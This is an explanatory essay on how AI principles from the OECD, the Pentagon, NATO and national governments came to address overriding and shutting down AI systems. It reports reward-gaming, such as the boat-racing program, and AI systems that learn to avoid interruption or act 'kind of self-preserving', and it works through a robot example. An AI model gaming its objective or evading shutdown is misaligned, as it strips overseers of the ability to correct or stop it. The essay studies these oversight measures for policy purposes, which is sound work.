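In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". On 8 November 2023 it removed the reference to humans defining the objectives, and redefined an AI system as one that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to produce outputs.

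The OECD said it revised the definition to keep it technically accurate and to reflect new technology, including generative AI. It gave no specific reason for the change on objectives, saying only that it was clarifying that they "may be explicit or implicit". It also added "content" to the possible outputs, so that the definition clearly covered systems that write text or make pictures, and acknowledged that some systems continue to evolve after people start using them.

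The OECD posted the new definition on LinkedIn and, to its surprise, received an unprecedented number of comments. It responded with an article explaining the change, co-written by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had long warned against building machines that pursue fixed objectives.

An objective is explicit if somebody writes it down, for example as a score to maximise. The boat-racing program in CoastRunners had an explicit objective that people had defined, so it fitted the 2019 definition. The definition was accurate in such cases, but it did not account for goal misspecification.

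Implicit objectives arise in training. Developers first train a chatbot to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, then reward answers that people rate highly. They choose the training data and the rewards, but they don't write down everything the chatbot ends up trying to do. It may learn to be helpful, to sound confident or to agree with the user, all of which can earn high ratings.

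The program trained to collect a coin is a simpler case. Suppose it completed 1,000 training runs with the coin in its usual place. A program whose goal was the coin would have earned the same reward in every run as one whose goal was to reach that place, so the reward could not favour either goal. A million such runs would have given no more information about which goal the program had learned than the first thousand.

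The OECD conceded that an AI system can have objectives that nobody wrote down when it dropped "human-defined". In 2019, both the OECD and the HLEG had written as though people simply gave AI systems their goals. But the OECD did not say that an implicit objective, which can be harmless or even useful, might also be one the system's makers would reject. It also did not ask developers to find out what implicit objectives their systems have, and the current transparency principle does not mention objectives.

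The OECD's digital policy committee approved the new wording on 16 October 2023, so it did not come from the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The G20's principles had no definition to update, but according to the OECD's 2024 report, both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted the new one. European law therefore now includes the concession that AI systems can have goals that nobody wrote down.

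### The clause on overriding, repairing or decommissioning

The OECD revised the principles themselves on 3 May 2024. The safety principle now calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", by which a system can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if it behaves in ways people do not want or threatens to do serious harm. The 2019 version called only for systems to be safe and for developers to keep records and manage risks.

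The OECD's 2024 report to ministers, dated nine days before the revision, proposed adding the clause on stopping AI systems "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". It called this a key topic at the Bletchley summit and at the summits planned for South Korea and France.

That reason does not appear in the principles, which call for the ability to override an AI system but do not mention the OECD's worry that people could lose that ability. The background note to the revised text says that the clause addresses "safety concerns". In its press release, OECD (2024) listed the clause first among the main changes, but explained the revision as a response to general-purpose and generative AI. In 2017, members of the European Parliament similarly kept a demand for human control but cut the sentence on how people might lose it.

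The Bletchley summit probably put loss of control on the OECD's agenda, though the OECD was already planning to revise its principles. In an interview on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, OECD deputy secretary-general Yoshiki Takeuchi named transparency and measures against misinformation among the issues involved (The Japan News, *OECD set to revise principles on AI in 2024*, 2023). The report that cited loss of control came out in April 2024.

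Misinformation still got more attention than control in the final revision. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compared the old and new versions and counted three new provisions. Two are about misinformation and the integrity of information, and the third is the clause on overriding systems. The OECD also moved record-keeping and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, reasoning that they apply to every principle and every stage of a system's life.

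Pressure from national governments does not seem to explain the new clause. In December 2023, a month after Bletchley, the OECD sent governments' delegates a questionnaire asking them to choose the five main risks of generative AI from a set list. Most respondents picked disinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Three governments also named other risks, such as polarisation and threats to human rights, but the report does not mention any that added loss of control. However, the chart of risks covers only seven respondents, while 46 countries had signed up to the principles, so the results are weak evidence of what governments in general thought.

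The governments that responded to the survey counted "alignment of AI systems objectives and human values" among the important policy priorities, alongside people's safety and data governance. The phrase would have been unusual in an official survey in 2019. But elsewhere in the same report, the OECD uses "values-alignment" for efforts to promote human rights, such as a Dutch rule that public authorities must assess how their algorithms affect fundamental rights. Some delegates may have had this meaning in mind rather than the problem of systems that pursue the wrong goal.

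### How much the new clause covers

In a case like the boat race, "repaired" is the most useful word in the clause, because a proper repair would mean changing the reward. None of the 2019 principles had called for that so directly.

The clause could also apply to a much more capable system. If a developer must ensure that people can override a system, a strict reader would conclude that the system must not be able to prevent them. That would make interruptibility, the problem Nick Bostrom described to the White House in 2016, part of the developer's job. But the OECD does not mention systems that resist correction, and a developer could reasonably think that an ordinary off switch is enough. The words "as appropriate" let developers and governments decide when they need more than that.

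People can use the mechanism only after they notice something wrong. The OECD calls for a response to harm or undesired behaviour, but it does not ask anyone to look for faults that resemble good performance. If a system had learned to impress its evaluators, they would see no undesired behaviour. The requirement to manage risks continuously might lead a careful developer to look for such faults, but the OECD does not mention them in its list of risks, which covers harmful bias, safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property.

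The OECD also changed the safeguard on human oversight, replacing "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", the exact name of the first of the HLEG's seven requirements. The match doesn't prove copying, but the EU took part in the OECD's work and had been using the phrase since 2019. The safeguard now extends to risks from use outside a system's intended purpose, deliberate misuse and accidental misuse.

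Goal misspecification does not clearly fit any of these three categories. OpenAI used its racing program for its intended purpose, and nobody misused it. The OECD's report says that accidental misuse can result from technical failures or unforeseen circumstances, which on a generous reading might include a badly chosen reward. Even so, the categories focus on how people use a system, though the fault may lie in what the system has learned to do.

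### What the revised text still leaves out

The OECD principles still do not mention AGI, superintelligence, alignment or loss of control. The word "control" appears only in "controlled environment", which refers to places where companies can test their products. The text calls for "long-term" public investment and "long-term expertise", but not for attention to long-term risks. The closest provision recommends that governments fund research on "challenging technical issues" in trustworthy AI, which a government could interpret to include work on alignment.

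*Evolving with innovation* defends this approach. The post says the principles address "tangible AI risks" such as cyberattacks, misuse and breaches of privacy "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD studies separately by trying to anticipate medium-term developments. This is the most direct explanation on the OECD's website for leaving out loss of control. However, the post carries a disclaimer that its opinions belong to its authors, and it is about the revision, so it can't establish what the drafters of 2019 had in mind. The explanation also fits poorly with the 2024 report, in which the OECD justified one of its main additions by citing what was still a potential risk of losing control.

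There is still a practical case for the approach. Some governments told the OECD that even the existing principles were too general to turn into concrete measures, and that they lacked the technical knowledge and money to do it. A principle on systems that did not yet exist would have been even harder to carry out. But a principle such as "Check that the system is pursuing the goal you intended" is no vaguer than a call for fairness, and it could have been applied to existing systems, such as an AI playing a boat-racing game in 2016.

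Since revising the principles in May 2024, the OECD has worked on putting them into practice. Its current copy of the Recommendation, dated 2026, lists no later revision. Costa Rica has led work on a toolkit for governments, according to Digital Watch, and the OECD has written guidance to help multinational companies check for harm from the AI they build, supply or use. The digital policy committee must report on the principles again by May 2029, five years after the revision.

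## Defence principles: from the Pentagon to NATO and into civilian rules

The OECD principles had no provision for stopping an AI system until May 2024. The US Department of Defense had adopted one in February 2020, and had used the words "loss of control" in its weapons policy since 2012. Military texts are therefore the best counterexample to the claim that early AI principles left control out. The advisers who drafted the Pentagon's principles even gave a reason to worry about control in a footnote to a supporting paper, where they wrote that AI systems might learn to disobey. Neither the principle that the Pentagon adopted nor the later texts that copied it included this reason.

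### "Loss of control" in the 2012 directive

On 21 November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described it as the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that could not finish an attack in the time its operator intended had to break it off or request further instructions. Operators needed clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Three senior officials had to approve any weapon outside a few permitted categories before development and again before use.

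The phrase "loss of control of the system" occurs 11 times in the directive. Three times it is followed by "to unauthorized parties", so the danger is that an enemy or a hacker takes over the weapon. The other eight times it ends at "the system", and the glossary does not define it. Anyone searching old documents for early warnings about AI could easily take these eight uses for such warnings.

They are probably just abbreviations. One refers back to the policy clause with the full wording, and two others come straight after requirements for anti-tamper mechanisms and information security. A somewhat broader reading is possible, because the Pentagon's definition of a "failure" included software errors and unexpected battlefield situations as well as cyberattacks. The Pentagon also told testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". That reading would cover a weapon that ignored its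 operator because of a bug, but the problem would still be one faulty machine. The directive contains nothing about a weapon whose goals differed from its makers', or one that worked against the people in charge of it.

The Department of Defense's January 2023 revision of its directive supports the narrow reading. In one clause, the department replaced "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". In another, it removed the reference to control and asked only that weapons be robust enough to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures". It also added a requirement that staff be able to audit and explain the technology. Paul Scharre, in notes published by the think tank CNAS (2023), linked this requirement to the rise of deep learning since 2012. The Pentagon thus stopped using the phrase "loss of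 control" in these clauses while updating the directive for modern AI, months before the Bletchley summit made the phrase a common term for a much larger danger.

### The board that wanted an off switch

The directive covered only weapons. The Pentagon's broader AI principles grew out of a protest at Google, where some 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify suspected militants. Google said it would not renew the contract. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), defence leaders knew they needed Silicon Valley's engineers and wanted to show a commitment to ethics. In 2018 the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, requested principles from the Defense Innovation Board, a civilian advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

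The board spent 15 months on the principles. It consulted more than 100 experts, read almost 200 pages of public comments and ran a wargame that drew on classified information, according to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019). It started with 25 draft principles and ended with five, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

A footnote in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the supporting paper for the proposal, explains that the board chose "traceable" to align with the OECD principles, which the United States had approved that May. The OECD principles had nothing like "governable", but the White House had used that word in its 2016 report on AI. The board's paper gives better evidence of a link to that report than the shared word, because it cites a talk on AI safety that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz gave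 at the 2016 workshop on safety and control, one of the events that preceded the report.

Board members changed the governable principle during the public meeting on 31 October 2019 at which they approved it, and the Pentagon changed it again before adopting it:

| Version | Ability required when a system goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Draft before the meeting | To "disengage or deactivate" systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
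| Board's proposal, October 2019 | "Human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of such systems |
| Pentagon's principle, February 2020 | To "disengage or deactivate" systems that show "unintended behavior" |

The draft seemed to make the AI system itself responsible for noticing the fault and shutting something down. Danny Hillis, a board member who had built AI systems, felt strongly that the word "human" should be included. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reports that he told the meeting that, in his experience, AI systems found "very tricky ways around the rules" he set them. He said some of their behaviour was "kind of self-preserving" and could diverge from what the designer wanted. He thought this was one of the most dangerous potential aspects of AI.

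Hillis was describing two of the problems that Nick Bostrom had raised with the White House three years earlier: systems that satisfy their rules without doing what people want, and systems that resist being stopped. Unlike Bostrom, Hillis was helping to write a government's principles, and the board changed its text as he wished.

His colleagues had more ordinary failures in mind. Michael McQuade, of Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a way to detect that a system was doing something unintended, and said the text was neutral on whether a person, conventional software or another AI should control the off switch. Milo Medin, of Google, suggested using simple if-then software to monitor the less predictable AI, or hardware that made certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compared this to the gear that kept machine guns on old fighter planes from firing when the propeller was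 in the way.

### What the supporting paper explained

The board wrote in footnote 85 of the supporting paper that "concerns over AI systems learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and gave this as a reason for its wording. It had also considered whether every AI system should have a complete off switch. It objected that the military already uses weapons that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, so a higher standard for AI "could constrain the Department". The principle was a compromise between these two concerns.

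The comparison with existing weapons is only partly convincing. A missile that nobody can recall still flies to the target someone chose for it, but an AI system that has learned to disobey might choose a different target and keep operating for much longer than a missile's flight.

The board's section on reliability also listed "mis-specifying a goal or value-function" among the ways a system's performance could go wrong during testing. It thought evaluators would need specific and objective measures of performance. That is good advice, but a specific and objective measure can still misspecify the goal, as OpenAI's boat-racing score did.

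The paper discusses interruption in more technical terms than any of the civilian principles. The board recommended designing systems for "safe interruptibility", where appropriate, and warned that this was "no easy task" for systems that keep learning. A system can learn to avoid being stopped without having any wish to survive. Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 10 points or a long one worth 8. Operators interrupt half of its trips along the short route, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. The short route is therefore worth 5 points on average (½ × 10 + ½ × 0), so the robot learns to take the long one, where it is not interrupted.

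Engineers can avoid this by having the robot judge each route as though nobody would interrupt it, so that the short route still counts as 10. The board cited research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some learning systems can behave optimally despite interruptions. Interruption was therefore already a practical engineering problem, with some published results, when the Pentagon was writing its principles.

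In the paper's last and strictest advice under this heading, the board wrote that if using a system fully might lead to unintended harmful outcomes, the Pentagon "should not use that system".

### What the Pentagon shortened

*DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Defense's February 2020 announcement, has the same five headings as the board's proposal, with shorter text under each. The Pentagon cut "human or automated" and "escalatory" from the governable principle and changed "unintended harm or disruption" to "unintended consequences", without giving reasons.

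Little was lost in practice, because "human or automated" had never guaranteed that a person would control the switch, and "unintended behavior" includes escalation. Klare did think escalation particularly concerned arms control specialists, because a system that escalated a crisis might contribute to a nuclear one. Like the draft that Hillis had wanted to change, the adopted sentence left unclear whether a person or the system would do the deactivating. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said of the requirement that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

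Two other cuts matter more for control. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development, deployment and use, but the Pentagon left out "outcomes". The board also wanted each system tested for "robustness" (roughly, whether it keeps working properly when conditions change). The Pentagon replaced this with "effectiveness", and a system with the wrong goal could pass a test of effectiveness.

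The adopted principles include nothing from footnote 85. They require a system to have an off switch but don't mention that the system might learn to avoid being switched off.

### NATO, Britain and the Political Declaration

NATO's *Principles of Responsible Use* (October 2021) also include a governability principle. It requires AI applications to make it possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when systems show unintended behaviour. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, has a similar clause but does not label it "governability".

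| Text | Avoiding problems | Stopping a system |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2020 | "Detect and avoid unintended consequences" | "Disengage or deactivate" |
| NATO, 2021 | The same words | "Such as disengagement or deactivation" |
| Britain, 2022 | No matching phrase in the five principles | No matching phrase in the five principles |
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | The same words | "Disengage or deactivate" |
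| Political Declaration, November 2023 | The same words | "For example by disengaging or deactivating" |

This much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The shared words are in the same order, with the same two verbs for stopping a system, and the Pentagon used them first. The drafters also had contact with each other. Representatives of partner countries took part in an informal Pentagon working group on AI principles, which met 13 times during the board's study. The overlap with the Political Declaration is easier to explain, because the United States led the drafting of both texts.

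The Pentagon required the ability to deactivate a system, but NATO made deactivation one example of a possible response. The Political Declaration changed in the same way between February and November 2023. The looser wording has a practical justification, since switching off an aircraft's software in flight could be worse than the fault. But it also allows a government to comply without building an off switch, provided it has some other way to respond.

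Britain is the exception. It agreed to the governability principle with other NATO members in 2021, but this did not oblige it to repeat the principle in national policy. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which its Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, sets out five principles, and governability is not among them. The closest is its principle on responsibility, which calls for clearly defined means by which people exercise "human control" throughout a system's life. That could be broader than an off switch, because it covers design and testing too, but it does not specify what people must be able to do if a system misbehaves.

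### From the military to civilian agencies

Donald Trump signed an executive order on trustworthy AI in the federal government on 3 December 2020, ten months after the Pentagon adopted its principles. The order set nine principles for agencies outside defence and intelligence. One required these agencies to maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI applications whose performance or outcomes were inconsistent with their intended use.

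The order cites the Pentagon's principles as an example of what other agencies had already done, and two of its three verbs also appear in those principles, in the same sequence. The White House therefore very likely adapted the military wording.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that show performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use. The verbs and the condition are almost exactly those of the executive order. NIST also wanted organisations to assign responsibility for these mechanisms and make sure that people understood it, which is a useful addition because a shutdown mechanism does little good if nobody knows who is supposed to use it.

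American civilian guidance therefore had a shutdown provision before the Bletchley summit and more than a year before the OECD added a clause on overriding, repairing or decommissioning AI systems. The United States belongs to the OECD, so its officials could have suggested the idea. But the OECD used none of the three verbs in the American executive order, which has no equivalent of "repaired". The OECD also attributed the change to the debate about people losing control of AI, not to American practice. The similarity suggests American influence but does not prove it.

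### What an off switch can and can't do

Governability has one advantage over most civilian principles. It applies whenever a system does something its makers did not intend, even if no one is harmed, so an engineer following the Pentagon's principle would have had grounds to stop OpenAI's boat.

For that to work, someone or something has to notice the fault, respond in time, and use a switch that works. If each step has a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the chance that all three succeed is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. A perfectly reliable switch would raise this only to 81 percent.

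Noticing a problem is often the hardest step. Medin's if-then monitor is well suited to actions a system must never take, such as firing through its own propeller. It is less useful against a misspecified goal, because engineers who didn't foresee the lagoon when they chose the score probably wouldn't have listed it as a forbidden place either. The board accepted that human supervision also has limits, since people "cannot be 'in the loop' all the time" given the speed, cost and number of decisions. It also worried about "flash crash" behaviour, in which rival AI systems react to each other.

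The last step, shutting the system down, may fail if the system has learned to avoid interruption. Testing the switch on a system that does not resist would not reveal the problem. Testers would have to check whether the system behaves differently when people are likely to stop it, and the Pentagon's principle does not call for this.

Governability also offers little protection when a system works as designed on bad information. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) covers a missile strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people, mostly young girls, on the first day of the American campaign against Iran. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that old information had led Maven, by then a targeting system, to pick the school, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. The New Yorker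 reported that a person needed only four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. If Baker is right, the software did nothing that would have triggered a shutdown, and having a person in the process did not prevent the strike.

### Where the Pentagon stands in 2026

Deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the Pentagon's five principles in a 2021 memorandum, according to the Department of Defense. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the department to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy does not mention the five principles.

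The Department of War (2026) document states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which would have been surprising in any of the earlier principles. Hegseth did not define alignment. He may have meant the word in its technical sense or, since the sentence comes in a passage about speed, agreement among the department's many offices. If he meant the technical sense, the Pentagon had gone from omitting the risk to accepting it.

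Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department should remove obstacles, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 2020 principles are not set by statute. He did not repeal them, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy.

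In the strategy, Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" to require models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. AI service contracts were to include the words "any lawful use" within 180 days.

These terms conflicted with limits that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted to keep. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November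 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute is about which people should control an AI system, whereas Hillis had worried that nobody would. These concerns can conflict. A company that can change or disable its model remotely could do so while soldiers are relying on it in battle. But the company also knows the most about how it trained the model, and might be the first to discover that the model has learned the wrong goal.

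In June the White House sided with the government. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. A company could still repair a faulty model, but it would need permission first.

The same memorandum covers control in more detail than Hegseth's strategy. It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and makes research on these qualities a priority. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to governability but does not mention switching the system off. Steerability is the new idea, which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". This is closer to alignment than anything in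 the 2020 principles, but it does not address whether the objectives are the right ones.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to revise Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect soldiers and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the 2023 version ensures that weapons "allow for termination".

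Another senator, Mark Kelly, tried to write the existing directive into law so that the Pentagon could not change it on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee added his amendment to the annual defence bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon, and the Senate provisions may not get through Congress. Even if Kelly's amendment passes, it would protect only the directive, which covers weapons. The governable principle, which covers all of the Pentagon's AI, would remain a policy that a defence secretary can change.

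## How national governments borrowed the wording, and the part consultants played

By the end of 2019, a government that wanted AI principles for civilian use could take much of the wording from the HLEG or the OECD. Malta, Australia and ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) all used sentences that readers can match to an earlier text. Saudi Arabia and Rwanda used the same general vocabulary, but its source is harder to identify. Consultants, aid agencies and non-profits helped with several of these documents, though governments that thanked them seldom said which parts they worked on.

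### EU sentences in Malta and Australia

In the Malta.AI Taskforce's *Malta: Towards Trustworthy AI* (2019), the Maltese government said it had based its framework on the HLEG's guidelines and the OECD principles. It had also considered the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and the work of the engineers' association IEEE. The framework's four principles are the same as the HLEG's.

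Australia's route was less direct. Data61, part of the government's science agency, proposed eight principles on 5 April 2019, according to Conventus Law (2019). The HLEG published its final guidelines three days later. In May, the digital rights group Access Now (2019) criticised the Australian draft for relying on "net-benefits" instead of human rights, and urged the government to learn from the EU guidelines. The final version, the Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019), came out in November. It has no principle on net benefits, but it does have one on "human-centred values", and that principle contains several of the HLEG's phrases:

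| HLEG, April 2019 | Malta, 2019 | Australia, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "Full and effective self-determination over themselves" | The same words | "Full and effective control over themselves" |
| "Augment, complement and empower human cognitive, social and cultural skills" | The same words | The same words |
| "Unjustified surveillance, deception and unfair manipulation" | The same words | The same three dangers in a different order |

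The second line of the table has ten identical words in a row, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The Australians probably added them while revising the draft, although they could have taken some phrases from the HLEG's earlier version of December 2018. Access Now had asked for this kind of change, and one of its staff sat on the HLEG, but other people may have recommended the EU guidelines too.

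The Australian government credits no foreign text on its AI principles page, and it keeps the background material separately in the National Library's archive. The principles' list of people who need transparency, from users to accident investigators, also closely resembles one that IEEE had published. A reader who relied on citations would miss both borrowings.

Australia's one change of wording in the first line of the table produced the phrase "full and effective control", which refers to people keeping control over themselves. Someone who finds the phrase through a keyword search could mistake it for a demand for control over machines.

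### From Singapore to ASEAN

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI in February 2024. ASEAN (2024) acknowledged drawing on UNESCO's recommendation and the HLEG's guidelines, and mentioned Singapore's and the OECD's texts as examples of existing work. This understates Singapore's influence, since the headings of the guide's four main chapters come from Singapore's framework.

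Singapore had itself borrowed heavily. In the first edition of its framework, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), the country's data protection commission said that it aimed to "collect a set of principles" and arrange them by theme. The second edition, in 2020, has an annex of 12 principles, in which PDPC credited IEEE, the European Commission, the OECD, an American software trade association and FAT/ML, a group of academics working on fairness in machine learning. Some of the wording then travelled on to ASEAN:

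| Earlier text | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: "the respect of the above principles" | "The respect of AI ethics and principles" | "Respect for AI ethics and principles" |
| FAT/ML: "discriminatory or unjust impacts when comparing across different demographics" | "Discriminatory or unjust impacts across different demographic lines" | "Discriminatory or unjust impacts across different demographics" |
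| None known | "Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making" | The same words |

Singapore even kept a small mistake in the OECD's English, "the state of art". Singapore's drafters changed "the above principles" to "AI ethics and principles" because the OECD's other principles no longer appeared above the sentence. ASEAN used the same odd replacement, which suggests its drafters worked from Singapore's version, not the OECD's.

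ASEAN borrowed its definitions without naming the sources. Its definition of "AI" is almost the same as the one in NIST's framework of January 2023, and its footnote explaining "AI actors" nearly matches UNESCO's text. The definition of AI refers to "a given set of objectives", a phrase that goes back to the OECD's 2019 definition. ASEAN's ministers endorsed this wording three months after the OECD had changed it to cover implicit objectives. Borrowers can easily end up with an older version of a text, particularly if they copy it from another borrower.

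Singapore's influence continued in ASEAN's second guide, on generative AI, published in January 2025. In *Launch of Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the law firm Baker McKenzie found the guide's nine policy recommendations "generally similar" to those in Singapore's own framework for generative AI. Singapore had the most material to offer. According to an ASEAN business bulletin (2024), six member states had issued national AI policies, while Singapore alone had issued 25 governance initiatives.

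ASEAN encouraged local authorities to refer to its 2024 guide when they wrote their own policies. A ministry that did so could adopt a sentence that American academics had written and that Singapore and then ASEAN had reused, and it might reasonably cite only ASEAN.

### What UNESCO's recommendation offered borrowers

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, far more countries than had backed the OECD's text. The Recommendation also covers handing control to machines in more detail. Its section on human oversight accepts that people may choose to "cede control in limited contexts", but says that the choice must remain theirs and that an AI system can never take over ultimate human responsibility. It also says that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI.

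Throughout the section, people give up control deliberately. A government that copied it would have a rule about when to delegate a decision, but none about a system that people had not meant to put in charge. UNESCO's members did consider the long term in one passage, where they wrote that AI could eventually challenge people's sense of their own experience and agency. This concern is about how people will see themselves, and it would apply even if every machine did exactly what its makers intended.

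### Saudi Arabia and Rwanda

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority published seven draft principles in September 2022. According to the Saudi Gazette, the authority wrote them after analysing "global and domestic standards", which the newspaper did not name. The seven are fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefits, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability and responsibility.

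Most of these principles appear in the OECD's or the HLEG's texts in some form. Two of the pairings, "privacy and security" and "reliability and safety", are also headings in Microsoft's AI principles, but the phrases are too short and ordinary to show that they were borrowed from anyone. The explanation under "humanity" is a little closer to the international texts. Baker McKenzie's summary of the 2023 version, *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, mentions "fundamental human rights" and a "human-centric design approach", but also cultural values.

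A government can change its justification for AI principles and still use the same headings. *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes a newer Saudi framework that bases its general principles on Islamic values such as justice and human dignity, then sets out seven principles much like the earlier ones.

Rwanda's AI policy resembles others mainly in its vocabulary. *The National AI Policy* (2023), from the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, uses "responsible", "trustworthy" and "AI system lifecycle", all common terms by then. The ministry wanted regulation "aligned with emerging global standards and best practices", and planned to join international discussions at bodies including the OECD and UNESCO. It also listed Singapore's PDPC among the organisations shaping responsible AI. These references show where Rwandan officials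 were looking for ideas, but most of the policy is about skills, data and computing power, and the OECD's and UNESCO's ethical principles were little use as a template for those subjects.

Statistical comparison can reveal groups of similar strategies. In *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) applied latent Dirichlet allocation to the strategies of 54 countries. This technique treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. A word's expected share of a document is its probability in each topic multiplied by that topic's share of the document, added up over all topics. If "trustworthy" makes up 2 percent of the words in an ethics topic and appears in no other topic, it should make up about 1.4 percent of the words in a document that is 70 percent ethics.

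The strategies fell into clusters that roughly followed language and history. In the foreword, David Bray describes a European Union cluster, an East Asian cluster, a Latin American cluster led by Spain, and a cluster of British influence led by the United Kingdom. That fits the idea that governments imitate countries they already have ties with. But the technique ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "people control machines" from "machines control people" and, like the theme counts, can't detect a borrowed sentence.

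### What the advisers did

The group that devised Malta's AI framework probably included a commercial consultant. According to the Government of Malta's *Launch of public consultation on ‘Malta Towards Trustworthy AI’* (2019), this was the taskforce's legal and ethical group. Malta's national strategy, *The Ultimate AI Launchpad* (2019), lists the group's ten members without their employers. One of them, listed as Cathey Cobey, is very probably the Cathy Cobey who led advisory work on trusted AI at the accounting and consulting firm EY.

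If so, EY had someone in the group that wrote the framework. We can't tell from that which passages she worked on, and the passages that match the HLEG's can be explained without a consultant's involvement. Malta is an EU member, it named the guidelines as a foundation, and its taskforce had been following them since the December 2018 draft, according to Malta Business Weekly's *Malta launches public consultation for developing national AI strategy*.

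The phrases that Malta shares with Australia aren't evidence that a consultant supplied the wording, because all of them were in the published guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG). A contract or a marked-up draft might show whether a consultant did, but the Maltese government's published accounts of the work include neither.

The ASEAN guides also use consultancies as examples. The 2024 guide has a case study on EY, and ASEAN (2025) has one on Accenture's internal programme for responsible AI. These case studies are good publicity for firms that sell advice on the subject, but they don't mean that the firms wrote the guides.

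Singapore's records give firmer evidence of companies' involvement. The Personal Data Protection Commission thanked 38 organisations and individuals for feedback on its 2020 framework, including the consultants Accenture and PwC and the technology companies Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It also said some of the principles in its annex came from industry feedback, but didn't say which. Companies therefore contributed to a text that ASEAN later drew on, by commenting on a draft, as businesses routinely do. The acknowledgements don't include what each company asked for, so they can't show whether any of them wanted a subject left out.

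Advisers had a larger documented role in Rwanda, and they were not commercial. The ministry credits three of them with supporting its policy:

- The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The Rwandan government engaged it in 2020 and 2021 to help with a national strategy, ethical guidelines and a plan for carrying them out, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2020 Pre-Event 27 AI Commons for Humanity* (2020).
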